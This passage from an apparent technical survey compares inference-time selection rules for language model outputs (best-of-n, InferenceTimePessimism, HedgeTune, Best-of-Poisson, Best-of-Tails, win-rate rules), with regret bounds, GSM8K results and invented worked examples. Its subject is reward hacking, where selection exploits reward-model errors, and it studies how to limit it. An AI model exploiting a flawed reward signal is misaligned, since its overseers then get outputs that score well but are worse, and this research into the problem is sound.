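4. Return the first accepted output, or one more random draw if none passes.

For five scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, with R = 1 and β = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.6, because the two highest scores exceed it by 0.2 and 0.3, which sum to five times β. In the third step, an output that scores 0.9 has a 75 percent chance of acceptance and one that scores 0.8 has a 50 percent chance. The rule never accepts an output that scores below 0.6, whereas best-of-n always returns the output with the highest score.

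If the cut-off is accurate, the density ratio never exceeds (R − t)/β, which is 4 in this example. That is also the average number of draws before an acceptance. This bound doesn't depend on n, so once there are enough draws to estimate t and find an acceptable output, more draws have almost no effect.

For n above a constant times (R/β)·ln(R/(βρ)), the regret is at most a constant times

ρ√C + βC + ρ²/β.

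A large β makes the rule too cautious and increases the term βC, while a small β exposes it to the reward model's errors and increases the term ρ²/β. At β = ρ/√C all three terms equal ρ√C, which matches the lower limit for any rule up to a constant. With R = 1, C = 4 and ρ = 0.05, each term is 0.1, compared with 0.31 for best-of-n at its best n, again without constants. The number of draws InferenceTimePessimism needs to achieve this grows like 1/ρ, and Huang and colleagues prove that no rule can match its guarantee with substantially fewer. Rejection sampling for exponential weights could need about e^(R/β) draws, which is more than 10¹⁷ when R/β is 40.

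The guarantee sets a floor under true quality at large n. Quality can still decline as n grows if it starts above that floor.

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with about 20,000 answers per problem from each of four small language models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, first for InferenceTimePessimism and then for best-of-8,192. The columns are four reward models, ordered from smallest to largest.

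| Base model | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | 0.3 / −3.1 | 1.3 / 1.2 | 5.4 / 5.7 | 4.8 / 5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.2 / −12.1 | 25.4 / 22.5 | 57.3 / 58.3 | 53.2 / 63.7 |
| Llama-3-3B | 5.2 / −4.4 | 14.4 / 11.5 | 27.5 / 27.4 | 29.7 / 30.5 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 did worse than no selection, and InferenceTimePessimism avoided the damage. With the strongest, best-of-n beat InferenceTimePessimism every time, by more than ten points for Mistral. On one problem that Huang and colleagues examined closely, ArmoRM gave its highest score to a correct answer. When the top of the ranking is that reliable, caution makes selection worse.

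The comparison also favors InferenceTimePessimism, because the table uses the best β for each setting but a fixed, very large n for best-of-n. Huang and colleagues report that the two methods perform about equally when n is well tuned, which they attribute to scoring answers only as right or wrong. For a range of β, InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy was less sensitive to n than best-of-n's, but avoiding the decline entirely usually required tuning β. A user who can tune β can also tune n, so on such tasks the main benefit is some protection against choosing n too large.

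### HedgeTune and Best-of-Poisson

A user with labels can tune the rule on data instead of relying on a bound. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* offers an algorithm for this called HedgeTune. It needs a set of outputs with both a proxy score and a true quality, although a stronger reward model or a language model can stand in for the true judge. HedgeTune converts the scores to ranks and looks for the n at which mean true quality stops rising. Differentiating the integral for mean true quality with respect to n gives the condition

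∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0,

which a root-finding method such as bisection solves. Similar conditions set the strength of soft best-of-n for a given pool size.

Mean true quality, plotted against n, has at most one turning point if the calibration curve itself has at most one. The search relies on a theorem that omits this condition and covers any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. Suppose answers are correct at ranks between 0.5 and 0.9 and above 0.9999, and wrong elsewhere. Accuracy starts at 0.40, peaks at 0.60 with three draws, drops below 0.01 near n = 65 and rises to 0.63 by n = 10,000. The derivative is zero at both the peak and the trough, so a root finder could return the worst n. Computing the whole best-of-n curve from a labeled pool avoids the problem.

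Best-of-Poisson, from the same work, draws k from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and then returns the best of k + 1 outputs. Averaging the best-of-n density over k gives

w(u) = (μu + 1) · e^(μ(u−1)).

The largest ratio is μ + 1, the average number of draws. Because μ can take any positive value, users can adjust the selection strength more finely than with a whole number n.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents Best-of-Poisson as a near-exact substitute for KL-regularized training, with a KL gap of at most 0.007 nats at the same mean score. That figure applies only to uniformly distributed scores, such as ranks, but KL-regularized training normally uses raw scores. In the earlier example, where one output in a thousand is faulty, Best-of-Poisson with an average of 16 draws returns a faulty output 1.6 percent of the time, the same as best-of-16.

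The experiments used both artificial and trained reward models. In the artificial case, the proxy score equaled true quality except among the highest-scoring outputs, where higher scores meant lower quality. When this reversal affected the top 5 percent of 60,000 summaries, tuned soft best-of-n had about 10 percent higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n from roughly 50 draws onward. The trained reward models had only 44 million parameters, and another reward model, AlpacaRM, judged true quality. Where true quality rose and then fell, tuning each rule found settings near the peak. Where the proxy was at odds with true quality throughout, the best setting was no selection. These results show that tuning works when the labels match the eventual judge, but tuning on a flawed substitute will produce settings that reflect its flaws.

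### Best-of-Tails

The rule in *Best-of-Tails* adjusts itself to each prompt, using only the scores. It scales them to lie between 0 and 1 and applies the Hill estimator to the gaps between the top scores and 1. The resulting estimate κ sets an exponent

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is a constant that the user picks. The rule then returns one of the n outputs at random, with weights

(1 + (α − 1)·U/λ)^(1/(α−1)).

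As α approaches 1, these weights become exponential, exp(U/λ), and at α = 2 they become linear. With λ = 0.1, an output that scores 1 gets 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 under exponential weights, 2.9 times at α = 1.5, and 1.8 times under linear weights. The density ratio never exceeds n, because the choice is always among n draws.

*Best-of-Tails* recommends linear weights for heavy tails and exponential weights for light ones, but it defines "heavy tail" in a nonstandard way. It models the probability that a score lies within g of the maximum as g^(1/κ) and calls the tail heavy when κ is large. At κ = 4, about 32 percent of outputs score within 0.01 of the maximum. At κ = ¼, only one in 100 million does. A heavy tail in this sense means that many outputs score close to the maximum, whereas the standard term means that a few outputs score far above all the others. A reader who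 finds a Pareto tail in raw scores therefore can't apply the advice directly.

The linear end of the range also differs from InferenceTimePessimism, which it is supposed to reproduce. The weight 1 + U/λ has no cut-off, so an output that scores 0.5 keeps more than half the weight of one that scores 1, however small λ is. InferenceTimePessimism with a small β would reject it. *Best-of-Tails* reports that its linear baseline stopped improving early. If the experiments used this formula, the missing cut-off may partly explain this.

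The tests covered GSM8K, harder maths problems, multiple-choice questions and open-ended instructions, with up to 1,024 draws. The adaptive rule reached higher true quality than the linear one and avoided the decline that best-of-n and soft best-of-n showed at large n. For the tasks with checkable answers, κ₀ was the median estimate across prompts, so half of the prompts got an α above 1.5 regardless of the reward model's overall tail.

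The paper acknowledges that its formula for α is a heuristic, that κ₀ and the number of top scores used in the estimate need validation, and that separate clusters of scores can distort the Hill estimate. A small group of faulty outputs with absurd scores is such a cluster. A more basic limitation is that α depends only on the shape of the score distribution, so it can't be used to tell whether the top-ranked outputs are good.

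### When the squared error is infinite

Huang and colleagues' regret bounds and those in *Best-of-Tails* both contain the root-mean-square error ρ. If the error has a Pareto tail with exponent 2 or less, ρ is infinite and so are the bounds, even at n = 1, where best-of-n returns a base output and the reward model has no influence. Both analyses exclude this case by assuming that scores and true quality have a fixed upper limit.

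With a real model ρ is finite, but a handful of outputs can determine it, and a sample that misses them will underestimate it badly. The bound can be loose even when ρ is known exactly. If one output in a thousand has an error of size R and the rest have none, then at n = 16 ρ√n is 0.126·R, while the bound based on the share of faulty outputs is 0.016·R.

Best-of-n avoids this problem if true quality is bounded. Applying any increasing function that maps the scores into the range of true quality doesn't change which output best-of-n selects, so the regret bound holds with the ρ of the mapped scores, which is finite. InferenceTimePessimism's weights depend on the size of the scores, so the user would have to apply the function before selection.

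### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block avoid squared error altogether. Block also worked on the regret analysis that found best-of-n suboptimal, but the later work reaches a more favorable conclusion by changing the goal from mean true quality to win rate. The win rate is the chance that the selected output is truly better than a random base output, with ties counting half. Let e be the share of base pairs that the reward model misorders, and let E_M be the part of π*'s probability that exceeds M times the base probability. The win-rate regret of best-of-n is then at most a constant times

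n·e·ln(1/e) + E_M, with M = n/ln(1/e).

They also prove that every rule that works by sampling and scoring has a worst-case regret of at least a constant times the smallest value of M·e + E_M over all M, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithm. The earlier worst cases matter less here because they depend on rare outputs with very large differences in quality, and a win rate counts a dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one each as a single loss. That seems reasonable for comparing writing styles, but win rate is a poor measure when a few outputs could do most of the harm.

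The change-of-measure bound on the true win rate, n/(n+1) − n·e, has explicit constants and is highest near n = 1/√e − 1. If the reward model misorders 0.2 percent of pairs (e = 0.002), the best n is 21, with a guaranteed win rate of 91 percent. At 2 percent, the best n is 6, with a guarantee of 74 percent. Once e exceeds 1/12, the bound doesn't guarantee a win rate above 50 percent for any n.

Real reward models often misorder more pairs than that. Tulu 3, in its normal input format, ranked 74 percent of maths pairs correctly. On tasks with right and wrong answers, two correct answers are truly tied, as are two wrong ones, and each tied pair that the reward model scores differently counts as half an error. At least half of all pairs are tied, so e is at least 0.25 for any reward model that never gives two outputs the same score. The guarantee is then empty even if every correct answer outranks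 every wrong one.

Sriraman and Block's rule picks at random from the top n/M of n draws. Its win-rate regret is at most a constant times E_M + M·e + 1/n, so extra draws can only improve the guarantee. If the opponent is a different model from the base model, the guarantee weakens by a factor equal to the largest density ratio between the two, and the 1/n term becomes √(M/n). A low e also doesn't guarantee a high mean true quality. In some constructed problems, chi-squared weights have a larger win-rate regret than this rule, by a factor that has no upper limit. But the work is purely theoretical, and M still needs tuning. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the dominant choice when users don't need protection against large n.

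### Three users, three decisions

Suppose the first user runs a programming assistant, has tests that check every answer, and can make up to 64 draws per request. In a labeled pool, 30 percent of programs are correct in the bottom half of the ranking, 60 percent between ranks 0.5 and 0.98, and 40 percent in the top 2 percent. These invented figures give the following accuracy.

| n | 1 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 64 |
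|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44.6% | 56.6% | 57.2% | 54.5% | 45.5% |

Using the whole budget would waste almost all of the gain. Drawing 64 programs and returning a random one of the best 16 would reach 58.4 percent, one point more than best-of-6 for about ten times the computation. The sensible choice is best-of-6, provided a second set of prompts confirms it. (If the tests can run on every live request, the user should return a program that passes and doesn't need a reward model.)

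The second user offers open-ended advice and has only scores. This user can't determine from a Hill estimate or Best-of-Tails whether selection will help. Best-of-8 is a reasonable starting point. Its winner has a mean rank of 0.89, compared with 0.985 for best-of-64, so going from 8 to 64 draws would raise the mean rank by only about 0.1 but increase the ceiling on the density ratio eightfold.

This user should then buy a few labels. In 200 blind comparisons between a best-of-8 answer and a random one, an observed win rate of 60 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it is high enough to show that selection helps. If the win rate is close to 50 percent or below, the user should turn selection off. The user should raise n only if a similar test at the larger n supports it.

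The third user suspects that a rare defect gives absurdly high scores to harmful outputs and wants at most one answer in 1,000 to be harmful. If the defect affects at most one base output in 10,000, the limit nδ allows n = 10. With more compute, the user could draw 200 answers and return one of the best 20 at random. This still makes no output more than 10 times as likely as under the base model, but raises the mean rank from 0.91 to 0.95. Training the model under a KL penalty would be a bad substitute, because a policy with the same KL divergence as best-of-10 could produce the harmful outputs 21 percent of the time.

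The figure of one in 10,000 needs evidence too. To rule out a higher rate with 95 percent confidence, the user needs about 30,000 base outputs with no faults. If faulty outputs outrank all others, the user can draw 300 outputs for each of 100 prompts and read only the 100 winners, because any pool containing a faulty output would have one as its winner. The prompts must resemble those in real use, because a defect that appears only on medical questions won't show up in a test on recipes.
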